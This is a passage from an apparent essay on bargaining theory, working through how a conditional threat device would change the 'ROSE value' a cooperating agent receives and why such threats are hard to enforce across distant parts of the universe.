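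Conditional threats can still work. Suppose that *i* had a free device that took $5 from *k* only if *k* didn't press. If the pair moved first, they could set the device, and *k* would press without payment and get −$3. If *k* moved first, it would still get −$2, so its ROSE value would be −$2.50. Raising the penalty to $500 would make no difference, because the threat can't bring the pair more than *k*'s help is worth to them. Even so, *k* would get less than if *i* and *j* had ignored *k*.

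A device like this has to detect whether *k* has pressed, which *i* cannot do from a distant part of the universe. At most, *i* could act on a prediction of *k*'s choice, and if the prediction were rough, *i* would sometimes punish a *k* that had helped.
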